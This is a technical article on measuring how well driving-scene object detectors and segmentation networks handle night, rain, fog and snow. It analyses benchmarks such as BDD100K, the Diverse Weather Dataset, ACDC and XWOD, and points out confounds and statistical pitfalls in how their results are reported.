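Lee and colleagues call their combined reference an "oracle", a common term for a model trained on labels from the target domain. Their own method beat the oracle, reaching 53.7 without any dawn or dusk labels. Unlike the reference detector, it uses estimated depth maps during training and classifies objects by comparing them with learned text descriptions. A reference shows only what one kind of model can reach on the hard images, so intrinsic difficulty measured this way shrinks when someone builds a better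 model.

### Why emptier images lower precision

Difficulty in this sense covers everything that makes a slice score lower, including differences that have nothing to do with light or weather. The number of objects per image is one of them. If an average image holds n objects, the detector finds a share r of them and it raises f false alarms per image, then

precision = rn ÷ (rn + f)

A detector's precision can differ between two slices of a dataset even when its recall and its number of false alarms per image are the same, because the slices can differ in how many objects each image contains. For example, a detector with a recall of 0.8 and one false alarm per image makes eight correct detections for each false alarm when there are ten objects per image, so its precision is 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89. With two objects per image, it makes 1.6 correct detections for each false alarm, so its precision is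 1.6 ÷ 2.6 = 0.62.

Density gaps this large occur in BDD100K. At a recall of 0.8 and one false alarm for every two images, a detector's precision for people would be 0.82 in city images by day (2.9 people per image), 0.62 in city images at night (1.0 per image) and 0.13 in highway images at night (one person for every eleven images). Average precision falls for the same reason, so a detector can lose many points of mAP between two slices even if it works equally well in both.

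The size of the effect depends on where the false alarms come from. Boxes on lamp posts and shadows don't need real objects nearby, so their number may stay about the same on an empty road. Duplicate and badly placed boxes occur only around real objects, so they become rarer as the objects do. If all false alarms were of this second kind, f would be proportional to n and density would have no effect on precision. Real detectors make both kinds of mistake. A tester can remove most of the problem by comparing recall at a fixed number of false alarms per image, or by using the same n in the formula for both slices.

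Precision at a fixed confidence cut-off can also change because the detector's confidence scores change. Becker and colleagues ran an unchanged person detector on general photographs with 17 kinds of computer-made damage. The cut-off that gave the best F1 was about 0.27 for clean images but about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. With a single cut-off chosen on clean images, F1 averaged 0.641 over all conditions, against 0.662 with the best cut-off for each. The loss is small on average, but AP does not show it, because AP covers every cut-off and a car has to use one.

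### Networks that adjust to the label

Researchers can also use environment labels in training. In *Domain-Aware Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that a car's surroundings change slowly. A car driving at night won't meet daylight within the next few minutes, so a small network that specialises in night images might replace a large one that handles all conditions.

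They first tried a separate detector for each condition. They divided BDD100K's training images by weather and time of day into 25 groups, ranging from 2 to 22,884 images. They trained one network on all the images, then trained a copy further on each group with at least 16 images. Together, the specialized copies scored a mAP50 of 37.1, slightly worse than the single network's 37.4. Half of the groups had 527 images or fewer, which is probably too few to learn from, and a specialized copy no longer benefits from what the conditions have in common.

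The second design shares the data across conditions. Each layer of the network's main part stores two or four sets of weights, and a small controller blends them into one set for the current condition, using a numerical summary averaged over all the images in that condition. The blended network is the same size as the original. With four sets of weights, it scored 40.0.

How they cut the data made almost no difference:

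| Labels that define the groups | mAP50, two sets of weights | mAP50, four sets of weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Time of day | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Time of day and weather | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| Time of day, weather and scene | 39.4 | 39.6 |

Time of day alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adding weather raises it by 0.3 points, and adding scene lowers it by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Weather may add so little because BDD100K's weather labels are noisy, or possibly because the network doesn't benefit from distinguishing weather conditions.

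Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks on how much the labels matter. When they gave the network the summary of a randomly chosen wrong condition, the score fell to about 36, below that of the ordinary network, so the blending does depend on the condition. Then they took the network with two sets of weights, trained on images grouped by time and weather, and grouped the test images by scene instead. It scored 38.5, the same as when they treated the entire dataset as a single condition. About half of the 2.2-point gain therefore remains without labels at test time and presumably comes from the extra weights available in training.

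The blends don't closely follow human categories. The blend for clear days was very similar to the one for rainy nights, although the two conditions differ in both weather and time of day. All of these scores cover the whole validation set, so they don't show whether performance improved more on night and rain images than on the rest.

### The Diverse Weather Dataset

Most recent work on domain generalisation for driving uses a fixed set of splits, the Diverse Weather Dataset, which Wu and Deng (2022) introduced in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*. Researchers train a detector on clear daytime images and test it on four other conditions: clear night, rainy dusk, rainy night and foggy day. The splits share seven object classes, including cars, people and motorcycles.

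The splits isolate weather and time of day less cleanly than their names suggest. Both rainy splits consist of BDD100K images with synthetic rain added, according to Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, even though BDD100K has thousands of images of real rain. There is no split for rainy day or clear dusk, so a low score on rainy dusk could be due to the rain or the dusk. The fog split mixes real and synthetic fog, as Lee and colleagues describe. The synthetic part is made from Cityscapes images, so it also has German streets and a different camera.

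The clear-day split probably isn't all clear either. It has 27,708 images, 19,395 of them for training. BDD100K has only 12,454 clear daytime images in its training set and 10,000 images of every kind in its validation set, too few in total to make up the split. Counting partly cloudy and overcast days as clear gives 24,267 images from the training set, and about 27,700 in total if the validation set has the same share of them.

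Image counts sometimes differ between papers. Lee and colleagues give different counts for some splits, and *CD-FKD* (2026) labels the 19,395 training and 8,313 test images of the clear-day split "Daytime-Foggy". This is evidently a mistake, because the same paragraph gives clear day as the training condition and 3,775 as the number of foggy images.

The table gives mAP50 for a plain Faster R-CNN and for Li and colleagues' method. Neither was trained on real images from outside the clear-day split. The last column gives results for Lee and colleagues' method, which was also trained on clear-night images. The image counts come from Li and colleagues.

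| Test split | Images | Plain detector | 2025 method | 2026 method, also trained on clear nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,313 | 50.2 | 57.7 | 55.5 |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 31.2 | 40.2 | 62.8 |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | 26.0 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | 12.1 | 20.2 | 29.7 |
| Foggy day | 3,775 | 32.0 | 38.6 | 38.3 |

The plain detector keeps only 24 per cent of its clear-day score on rainy nights, compared with 62 per cent on clear nights and 52 per cent at rainy dusk. Night and rain together are much worse than one would expect from either of the other two scores.

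Li and colleagues used an image generator to redraw clear-day scenes in various conditions, producing 11,233 extra training images. Adding these to the training set raised the plain detector's mean over the four unseen conditions only from 25.3 to 25.9. Their full method reached 34.7. It is designed to separate features shared by all conditions from those specific to one, and it blends conditions gradually during training. It also includes MIC, an existing domain adaptation method, which on its own raised the mean to 31.0.

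Much of this improvement seems to come from better detection in all conditions rather than from robustness to weather, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The mean score over unseen conditions rose by 9.4 points, but the clear-day score also rose by 7.5. The drop from clear to unseen conditions therefore shrank only from 24.9 to 23.0 points, although the share of the clear-day score retained in unseen conditions grew from 50 to 60 per cent.

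The 2026 column is not comparable with the other two, so the rise on rainy nights from 20.2 to 29.7 does not measure a year's progress. Lee and colleagues trained on clear-night images and used a smaller main network. Another method, OA-DG, scored 38.0 on clear nights without night training in the comparison by Li and colleagues, and 36.6 with it in the one by Lee and colleagues. The score of 62.8 on clear nights also stands out, at 7 points above the same method's daytime score and 13 points above its nearest rival. The usual protocol uses the clear-night images only for testing, so anyone who trains on them has to make a new split into training and test images, and the result depends on that split.

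Baselines vary even between papers that follow the original rules. The code that Wu and Deng released as *Single DGOD* (2022) includes a feature pyramid, which helps a detector find objects of different sizes, but the detector in their paper had none. The detector in *CD-FKD* also uses a feature pyramid. In Li and colleagues' paper, the plain detector scores 31.2 on clear nights in one table and 33.5 in another, a gap of 2.3 points that is larger than the differences between some of the methods they compare.

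Some methods meant for unseen conditions use text prompts that name the test conditions, such as "an image taken on a rain night". Lee and colleagues criticise this because the model shouldn't have that knowledge. The same objection applies to Li and colleagues, who generate images for five virtual conditions that exactly match the benchmark's five splits. A fairer test would include a condition that the developers hadn't prepared for, such as snow or low sun.

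### Training methods that use the labels

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the error measure a network learns to reduce) over all images. Fog makes up 0.2 per cent of the images in BDD100K, so it barely affects that average. Three well-known methods use labels to change this.

Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. If L_g is the average loss on group g and θ stands for the network's weights, training looks for

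min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

In practice, the group with the highest current loss gets the most weight. This helps if the loss is high because the group is rare. But if the group is intrinsically hard, its loss stays high whatever the network learns, and the other groups lose weight with little benefit.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to find features that have the same relationship to the label in every condition. It adds a penalty if the best final classifier on the network's features would differ between conditions. For example, two red lights might be strong evidence of a car at night but weaker evidence by day. The best classifier for night images would rely on them more, so the penalty would push the network towards features such as the shape of the car.

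CORAL, or correlation alignment, penalises differences between conditions in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features, so that night and day images produce similar statistics. Forcing the features to match may remove useful information if the images differ in content. For example, if night images contain fewer pedestrians, their features should differ from those of day images.

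Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and group DRO with ordinary training on the ten datasets in WILDS. They found a clear gain on only one dataset, which concerns toxic comments on the internet. Accuracy on its worst group was 56.0 per cent with ordinary training, 65.6 with CORAL, 66.3 with IRM and 70.0 with group DRO. The gains from CORAL and IRM were a side effect of the way Koh and colleagues had set them up, which made rare groups appear more often in training. Even 70.0 per cent was far below the average accuracy of 92.2 per cent over all comments.

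On the other nine datasets the methods did about as well as ordinary training or worse, sometimes much worse. The only detection task among them is wheat detection, where group DRO scored 47.9 and ordinary training 51.2. Koh and colleagues did not run CORAL and IRM on that task because they don't transfer easily to detection.

None of the ten datasets is about driving, and the results date from 2021. Still, the one success came on a subpopulation shift with a rare group, and the failures came mostly on conditions or places absent from training. For BDD100K, this would suggest that group DRO is more likely to help with snow, which has thousands of training images, than with fog, which has 130. A simpler option is to show the rare images more often during training, since repeating rare examples seems to have produced much of the gain on the comments dataset.

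### Choosing a model on the target data

Developers have to choose when to stop training and how strong a penalty to use, among other settings. If they base these choices on target scores, the target is no longer unseen, even if they never trained on a target image. Koh and colleagues therefore set aside a third group of conditions for making these choices. In their wildlife dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from different cameras. They found that choosing settings on shifted validation data gave results as good as or better than choosing them on more source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had found the opposite on datasets with fewer domains that differed more from one another, so the best procedure probably depends on how closely the validation conditions resemble the test conditions.

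The Diverse Weather Dataset has no such third group. Its four unseen conditions are all test data, and Li and colleagues use them to report what each component of their method contributes. This is normal practice, but it makes it easy to pick a version that scores well by chance. If a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. By comparison, the second-best and third-best methods in Li and colleagues' results are 0.8 points apart.

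### Models that may have met every kind of weather

Large pretrained networks make it even harder to separate seen conditions from unseen ones. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) froze DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and trained only an added detection part on labelled Cityscapes images. Domain adaptation methods usually label the target images with an averaged copy of the detector being adapted. The DINOv2 detector produced more accurate labels, although its detection part had been trained only on source data. A small detector trained with these labels beat the previous best result for adapting from Cityscapes to BDD100K by 7.6 points.

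A pretraining collection of that size may well contain photographs of rainy streets and dark roads, so the test weather may be new to the detector only in that it has had no labelled boxes for it. This hardly matters to a carmaker, since anyone can start from a pretrained network, but it does matter for a claim that a training method generalises to unseen weather, because the generalisation may come from the pretraining.

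Lee and colleagues offer a partial check. Their method builds on RegionCLIP, a detector pretrained on images with captions, and they note that the caption dataset doesn't overlap with their target datasets. This rules out pretraining on the same images, but not on other images of night or rain. Their comparison of methods with the same starting weights is more useful. On dawn and dusk images, pretraining on captioned images instead of ImageNet raised their baseline from 45.4 to 47.7, and their own additions raised it to 53.7, so most of the gain was not due to the choice of pretraining.

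### What a worst-slice score can hide

Averages hide poor results on individual slices of the data, which is the best argument for scoring a model on its worst slice. Koh and colleagues also report that shifts can compound. On their satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the images also came from later years than the training data. A tester who checks night and rain separately could miss a similar problem on rainy nights.

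The worst-slice score, however, is unstable because the worst slice is often small, and biased because chance helps decide which slice is worst. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.80 in each of ten slices, and each slice contains 100 pedestrians. Each measured recall then has a standard error of 0.04, and the lowest of the ten will average about 0.74, so the detector appears to have a weak spot that doesn't exist. Cutting the same data into more and smaller slices makes this worse, so two teams can compare worst-slice scores only if they use the same slices. BDD100K's 13 foggy validation images are an extreme case. If they showed 13 pedestrians in total, one more miss would lower recall by about 8 percentage points.

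To avoid the bias, a tester can find the worst slice on one half of the data and report its score on the other half. Setting a minimum size for slices in advance also helps.

A model may score poorly on its worst slice for reasons other than a lack of training data. Koh and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a pedestrian stopped by police in New York carries a weapon. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up over 90 per cent of the stops. Training on the groups with the worst performance did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. For driving data, the equivalent check is to train a model on the worst slice and see how much better it does there.

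Ranking models by their worst slice also leaves out how they perform on the other slices. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, all three detectors do worst on non-daytime images. On that slice the non-daytime detector beats the daytime one, 25.3 to 23.6, although it scores 4.7 points lower on daytime images and 2.5 points lower on the whole validation set. The randomly trained detector scores highest on both the worst slice (26.0) and the whole set (28.3), but scores 1.1 points lower than the daytime detector on daytime images.

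## Tests on images recorded in bad weather

BDD100K has too few foggy images to show how well a detector works in fog. Researchers studying fog, heavy rain or snow therefore often train on ordinary images and test on a separate dataset recorded in bad weather. The usual choice is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, released in 2021. It has 4,006 images from Switzerland, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and each is paired with an image of the same place taken by day in clear weather.

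A separate dataset also brings its own country, camera and labelling rules, all of which can change the score along with the weather.

### How ACDC pairs and labels its images

ACDC's creators drove their routes in bad conditions and again in normal ones, recording GPS positions each time. For each position p_i on the bad-weather drive, an algorithm chooses a position r_A(i) on the clear drive so as to minimise the total distance

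Σ ‖p_i − r_A(i)‖, where A(i) never decreases

The constraint on A keeps the matches in driving order. Without it, if a route passed the same junction twice, an image from one pass could be matched with one from the other, even though the car may have been facing a different way.

The images in each pair show the same buildings, kerbs and signs but different traffic. The pairs therefore control for the scene well in tests of how a model labels road surface or buildings, but less well in tests of how it detects cars and pedestrians.

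The pairs also help with labelling. Labellers first worked from the bad-weather image and left out any region they could not identify. They then returned to these regions with the clear image and the original video, spending up to 20 minutes per image and prioritising road users and distant or unclear objects. The first step assigned a class to about 85 per cent of all pixels, and the second to half of the rest.

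Most datasets have no such second view, so their labels are less accurate. ACDC reports that only 1,346 of the 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel labels show fog, night, rain or snow, and that the night-time labels contain severe errors. A model that correctly marks a dark pavement in one of these images can lose points because the label is wrong.

ACDC keeps a mask of the pixels that labellers could not identify from the bad-weather image alone, which it calls invalid. A model can earn credit for low confidence there. At a given confidence threshold, the score for each class is

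UIoU = (TP + TI) ÷ (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI (true invalid) is the number of invalid pixels where the model's confidence is below the threshold, and FI (false invalid) is the number of valid pixels where it is below the threshold. The final score is the average UIoU over many thresholds.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, 20 of them invalid. A model labels 70 of the valid pixels correctly and the other 30 pixels, including all 20 invalid ones, incorrectly, so its ordinary IoU is 0.70. If it has low confidence on exactly the 20 invalid pixels, its UIoU is (70 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.90. If it also has low confidence on 20 of the pixels it labelled correctly, its UIoU falls to (50 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.70.

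The networks of 2021 gained nothing from having their own confidence values counted in the score. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 70.0 when the test treated it as fully confident everywhere, but 67.8 with its own confidence values. It would have scored 73.3 with the true mask in place of those values. The possible gain was largest at night, from 59.2 to 67.1 for a version trained only on night images.

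### From Cityscapes to ACDC

Most segmentation tests on ACDC use models trained on Cityscapes. The two datasets use the same 19 classes and come from central Europe, so signs, buildings and vehicles look much alike. The region is therefore roughly constant, but the camera and labelling procedure differ.

In 2021, a DeepLabv2 network that scored 65.1 mIoU on Cityscapes scored 38.0 on ACDC. The ACDC paper tested eight domain adaptation methods on the same network, and most did no better than 38.0. The best, FDA, did worse than a model trained on 100 labelled ACDC images, which scored 47.1. Training on all the labelled ACDC training images gave 55.3. HRNet, a stronger network, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes. On ACDC, it scored 35.3 without ACDC training and 75.0 with it.

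With the fully trained models as test-to-test references, intrinsic difficulty accounts for 9.8 points of DeepLabv2's 27.1-point loss, and shift accounts for 17.3. For HRNet, which lost 45.1 points, the figures are 5.4 and 39.7. Shift was the larger part of the loss for both models, whereas it was the smaller part in the day-and-night experiment by Yu and colleagues.

Much of the shift on ACDC may have little to do with the weather. ACDC's creators trained DeepLabv3+ separately on each condition and tested each version on all four. These are the mIoU scores:

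| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on ACDC's night images raises the night score from 25.0 to 59.2. Training on its rain images instead raises the night score to 46.0, which is 61 per cent of that improvement. For fog, rain and snow, training on the most helpful other condition gives between 75 and 85 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the condition itself.

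One explanation is that the network adjusts to ACDC's camera, Swiss streets and labelling procedure, whatever the weather. Another is that bad conditions resemble each other, since rain also brings dull light and reflections. An extended release of ACDC makes it possible to test these explanations, because it adds labels for 1,503 of the clear images. If a model trained only on those images also improved greatly at night, the camera, streets and labelling procedure would be the likelier cause. The extended release has 5,509 labelled images in total and supports object detection as well as segmentation.

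### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen a long way since 2021, but night is still behind:

| Model | ACDC data used in training | Fog | Night | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 (2021) | None | 33.5 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet (2021) | All training labels | 74.7 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Best adaptation method (September 2026) | Unlabelled images | – | – | – | 75.7 |
| Generalisation method (October 2026) | None | 83.7 | 57.9 | 75.3 | – |

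The October figures come from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Its model builds on two large pretrained networks with frozen weights and was trained for segmentation only on Cityscapes. It scores higher than the fully trained HRNet of 2021 in fog, about the same in snow, and 7 points lower at night. The two models' scores may come from different parts of ACDC, so small differences between them mean little.

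Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the best adaptation score, 75.7, in *ICM*, 1.9 points above the previous best. In bad weather, models often confuse surfaces such as a snow-covered pavement and the ground beside it, and their method aims to reduce this error. It divides an image into 64 patches and, within a class, replaces pixels in patches where the model is not confident with pixels from patches where it is. It then trains the model to give the same answer as before the change. The score is slightly above that of the fully trained HRNet, but a newer network trained with full ACDC labels would presumably score higher.

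Better networks account for much of the progress. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports scores of 58.7 with the old DeepLabv2 and 72.9 with HRDA, a newer design. The 58.7 is higher than the 55.3 that DeepLabv2 reached in 2021 with all the labels, so a "fully trained" reference score is not an upper limit. Strong networks still score lower in adverse conditions. In *FRIEREN* (2025), a model that scored 81.9 on Cityscapes scored 61.9 on ACDC, and self-training on unlabelled ACDC images raised that only to 66.1.

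The gap between two methods can differ between ACDC's test and validation sets. With DeepLabv2, the 2026 method is 10.7 points ahead of the earlier Refign on the test set but only 0.3 points ahead on the validation set. This discrepancy is more likely due to a difference in how Refign was run than to the images.

A higher mIoU also does not necessarily mean that the model finds more road users, because sky is one of the 19 classes and has the same weight as people. At night, the DeepLabv2 of 2021 had an IoU of 2.9 for sky and 44.1 for people. Over all conditions, the 2026 method with the same network raised the IoU for sky from 44.2 to 94.2, but for people only from 43.1 to 53.8. Sky therefore contributed 2.6 points of the 20.7-point rise in mIoU, and people 0.6.

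### Differences between ACDC's own conditions

ACDC's camera was in front of the windscreen for the night and clear recordings and behind it for fog, rain and snow. A comparison of clear and rainy images therefore includes the effect of the glass and any reflections, dirt or drops on it. That may be realistic for a dashcam, but it is less relevant to a camera mounted on the roof. The same problem affects comparisons of night with rain, but not of night with clear conditions.

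ACDC also includes only intense examples of a single condition. It has no drizzle, light mist or rain at night, although rainy nights had by far the lowest scores in the Diverse Weather Dataset. *MUSES*, another dataset of driving in bad conditions, does combine times of day with rain and snow. BDD100K's "rainy" label includes drizzle, so a drop in scores measured on ACDC should not be expected on BDD100K, or vice versa.

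The traffic also differs between conditions. Few trucks appear in the night images, possibly because Switzerland bans heavy trucks from driving at night. When DeepLabv3+ was trained and tested on each condition separately, its IoU for trucks was 8.3 at night and between 61 and 70 in the other conditions. Leaving out trucks would raise the night mIoU from 59.2 to 62.0.

### Training on BDD100K and testing on ACDC

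Mahin and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of object detection on ACDC. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC and on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images. Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which find and classify objects in a single step. The other two are Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The test covers cars, buses, trucks and people.

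The table gives the change in mAP50 from clear BDD100K to each ACDC condition, as a percentage of the clear score:

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | +0.9 | −29.4 | −23.5 | −57.5 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | −0.2 | −24.6 | −23.3 | −52.8 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | +0.9 | −24.1 | −24.4 | −53.6 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | +7.2 | −19.2 | −16.1 | −50.4 | 0.80 |
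| DETR | 0.280 | −3.0 | −35.4 | −24.4 | −62.9 | 0.69 |

The Weather Robustness Index (WRI) is the mean of the four ACDC scores divided by the clear score, or the average share of the clear score that a model retains across the four conditions. On the index's scale, a WRI of 0.90 or more is highly robust, 0.80 to 0.89 is moderately robust, 0.70 to 0.79 is moderately weak, and anything lower is weak.

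Mahin and colleagues report the three gains in fog as drops of zero, but the table shows the gains calculated from their scores for each class. Faster R-CNN gained 7 per cent. Fog can't make cars and trucks easier to find, so something else about the foggy images, or chance, must have more than offset its effect.

The WRI counts gains over the clear score, which the drop formula ignores. Capping Faster R-CNN's foggy score at its clear score would lower its WRI from 0.80 to 0.79 and its rating from "moderately robust" to "moderately weak". Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI of the five models, even though YOLO11m scores higher in all four conditions.

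DETR's low rating may be due more to its training than its design. All five detectors trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, but DETR usually needs longer training and a lower learning rate. Its clear-weather score is half that of Faster R-CNN, which suggests it had not learned the task properly even for clear weather.

### Which objects cause the drop

The mean over four classes gives buses and trucks as much weight as cars and people. The ACDC night images in this test contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks make up less than 3 per cent of these objects but account for 73 per cent of the drop in YOLO11m's score. Its mean falls by 54 per cent over all four classes, but by 27 per cent over cars and people alone. The other detectors lose between 28 and 39 per cent on cars and people.

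In fog, averaging across classes has the opposite effect and can hide a drop. All five detectors score 9 to 13 per cent lower on people, but for YOLO11m a higher score on only 23 buses cancels the loss on 238 people. The lack of an overall drop in fog is therefore a poor guide to pedestrian safety.

Some of the truck loss is also a consequence of how rare trucks are. On clear BDD100K images, YOLO11m has a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.67 for trucks. With 0.62 trucks per image, that means about 0.18 false alarms per image. ACDC's night images contain only 0.045 trucks per image. If recall and the number of false alarms per image stayed exactly the same, precision would fall to

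(0.59 × 0.045) ÷ (0.59 × 0.045 + 0.18) ≈ 0.13

The measured precision at night was also 0.13. The detector raised fewer false alarms at night, about 0.07 per image, but found a smaller share of the trucks. Its average precision for trucks fell by 91 per cent, partly because of a real loss of recall and partly because there were so few trucks to find.

Recall drops in bad conditions, but the calibration scores do not reflect this. YOLO11m misses 64 per cent of people at night, compared with 45 per cent on clear BDD100K images. The three YOLO detectors have an expected calibration error below 0.03 in every condition, and the error is lower in each bad condition than in clear weather.

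### What changes together with the weather

Mahin and colleagues argue that training only on clear images isolates the loss caused by the environment. It does ensure that the detectors have not learned from labelled images of bad weather. But between the clear test and the ACDC test, several other things change as well:

| | Clear test (BDD100K) | Bad-weather test (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Switzerland |
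| Camera | Many drivers' dashcams | One recording project, with two camera positions |
| Image size | 1280 × 720 pixels | 1920 × 1080 pixels |
| Labelling | No paired clear view | Paired clear view and video for unclear regions |
| Cars per image | 11.1 | 4.1 to 4.8 |

These differences affect the score in different directions. Emptier streets lower precision, but they may also make cars easier to see because fewer are hidden behind others. ACDC's labelling probably makes the test harder, because a pedestrian the model fails to detect counts as a miss even if a labeller could identify them only with help from the video. American and Swiss trucks look different, which could affect scores for trucks more than for cars.

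The missing piece is a score on clear ACDC images. With it, the loss at night could be divided in two:

BDD clear − ACDC night = (BDD clear − ACDC clear) + (ACDC clear − ACDC night)

The first bracket covers differences in country, camera, labelling and street scenes, and the second is much closer to the effect of darkness. The same split would help explain the fog result. YOLO11m scores 0.68 on clear BDD100K images and 0.69 on ACDC's fog images. If it scored 0.75 on clear ACDC images, the real loss in fog would be 0.06, and the easier Swiss scenes would have hidden it.

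Mahin and colleagues use 1,661 rain images, but only 490 for fog, 496 for snow and 487 for night. They don't explain the difference. ACDC originally had about 1,000 rain images, and only about half of them had public labels, because its creators keep the test labels private. Labelled clear images from the extended release may have ended up in the rain set, in which case the true drop in rain would be larger than the reported 19 to 35 per cent. A list of the image files would show whether this happened.

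### How much 22 trucks can show

All three YOLO detectors have a recall of 0.2273 for trucks at night, which is 5 out of 22. Four decimal places suggest far more precision than 22 trucks can give. A 95 per cent confidence interval, here by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured recall, n the number of trucks and z = 1.96. With p = 0.227 and n = 22, this gives (0.315 ± 0.196) ÷ 1.175, or about 10 to 43 per cent.

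The 22 trucks in fog are enough to conclude that recall is lower than on the clear images, where YOLO11m found 59 per cent of 2,205 trucks, with an interval of about 57 to 61 per cent, but they are too few to rank the detectors. Faster R-CNN found 9 of the 22, with an interval of 23 to 61 per cent, which is only four more than the YOLO detectors found. The sample of 23 buses in fog is just as limited. Faster R-CNN found 17 of them, or 74 per cent, with an interval of 54 to 87 per cent, which includes its 58 per cent recall for buses on clear images.

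The formula also treats each box as an independent trial. Consecutive images from one drive may show the same truck, and a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the 22 boxes showed 11 trucks twice each, with the same outcome both times, the interval would widen to about 7 to 52 per cent. A tester would need about 270 independent trucks to measure a recall near 23 per cent to within 5 points.

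None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, so small gaps such as the one between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m in rain could come from that variation alone.

### XWOD and its cross-dataset gains

More images of bad weather would help with rare classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,010 real images with 42,924 bounding boxes for *XWOD*, using public archives, online videos and dashcams. The images show rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, flooding, tornadoes and wildfires. Flooding makes up 51 per cent of them because flood pictures are easy to find, and only 306 show fog.

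XWOD's labelling rule is nearly the opposite of ACDC's. XWOD's labellers marked only objects they could confidently identify despite the weather, and left out heavily obscured silhouettes. If a pedestrian is barely visible in fog, ACDC's labellers can use the clear image and the video to identify the shape, and failing to detect the person counts as a miss. Under XWOD's rule the person would have no box, so a detector isn't penalised for missing them and gets a false positive if it finds them. The same detector could have a higher recall on XWOD simply because the hardest objects are not counted.

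Per-condition scores on XWOD are hard to interpret as effects of weather. A YOLO11m detector trained on all seven conditions has a mAP50 of 69 per cent on tornado images, 60 in rain, 38 in snow, 23 in fog and 18 in wildfire scenes. The high tornado score is unsurprising because a distant tornado hides little of a nearby car. Snow has only about one motorcycle and one bicycle among its 5,599 boxes, but if either class occurs in the test images, it has the same weight in the mean as cars. The fog score can't be compared with the 0.69 that Mahin and colleagues measured for YOLO11m in ACDC's fog, because the training data, classes and images differ.

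The main claim for XWOD is that detectors trained on it do well on other bad-weather datasets without further training. Chen and colleagues compare their YOLOv8m with published baselines:

| Test dataset | Published baseline, mAP50 (%) | YOLOv8m trained on XWOD | Range over six XWOD-trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTTS (real haze) | 40.4 | 63.0 | 54.6 to 63.0 |
| DAWN (four weather types) | 32.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 to 59.9 |
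| WEDGE (AI-generated images) | 45.4 | 61.1 | 53.9 to 61.1 |

Even the weakest of the six detectors beats every baseline, so the gain does not come only from picking the best detector afterwards. But the choice of detector alone changes the score by 7 to 9 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the baselines differ in model, training data and protocol. For example, the WEDGE baseline is a Faster R-CNN and the DAWN baseline is an ensemble of several detectors.

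The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from XWOD's weather, its size or a newer detector. A tester could isolate the effect of weather by training the same YOLOv8m on an equally large set of clear-weather images, with the same classes and a similar number of boxes, and running the same three tests. Searching for duplicates between DAWN and XWOD would also help, because both contain images from the web.

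Chen and colleagues also define a harder test, in which a detector is trained on six conditions and tested on the seventh. This would measure domain generalisation with the same labelling rule throughout, but it would not hold the scene constant, because flood pictures contain far more people and bicycles than snow pictures.

### Controls for a sound test

The most useful control is a clear-weather score from the same dataset as the bad-weather score. ACDC's extended labels now allow this, at least for the 1,503 clear images that have them. A tester should use the clear images paired with the bad-weather ones and, for fog, rain and snow, add some clear recordings made from behind the windscreen. Without these recordings, the measured effect of the weather will include the effect of the glass.

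The labelling rule has to be the same for both sets of images being compared. Where a dataset marks regions that people can't make out, the tester can report recall twice, once for all objects and once for those that a labeller could recognise from the image alone. A large gap between the two would mean that many of the missed objects are ones a person would miss too.

Because traffic differs even between ACDC's paired images, the tester should compare recall at a fixed number of false alarms per image, separately for each class and object size. Traffic signs and traffic lights would allow an even better controlled comparison, since the same ones are present in both images of a pair.

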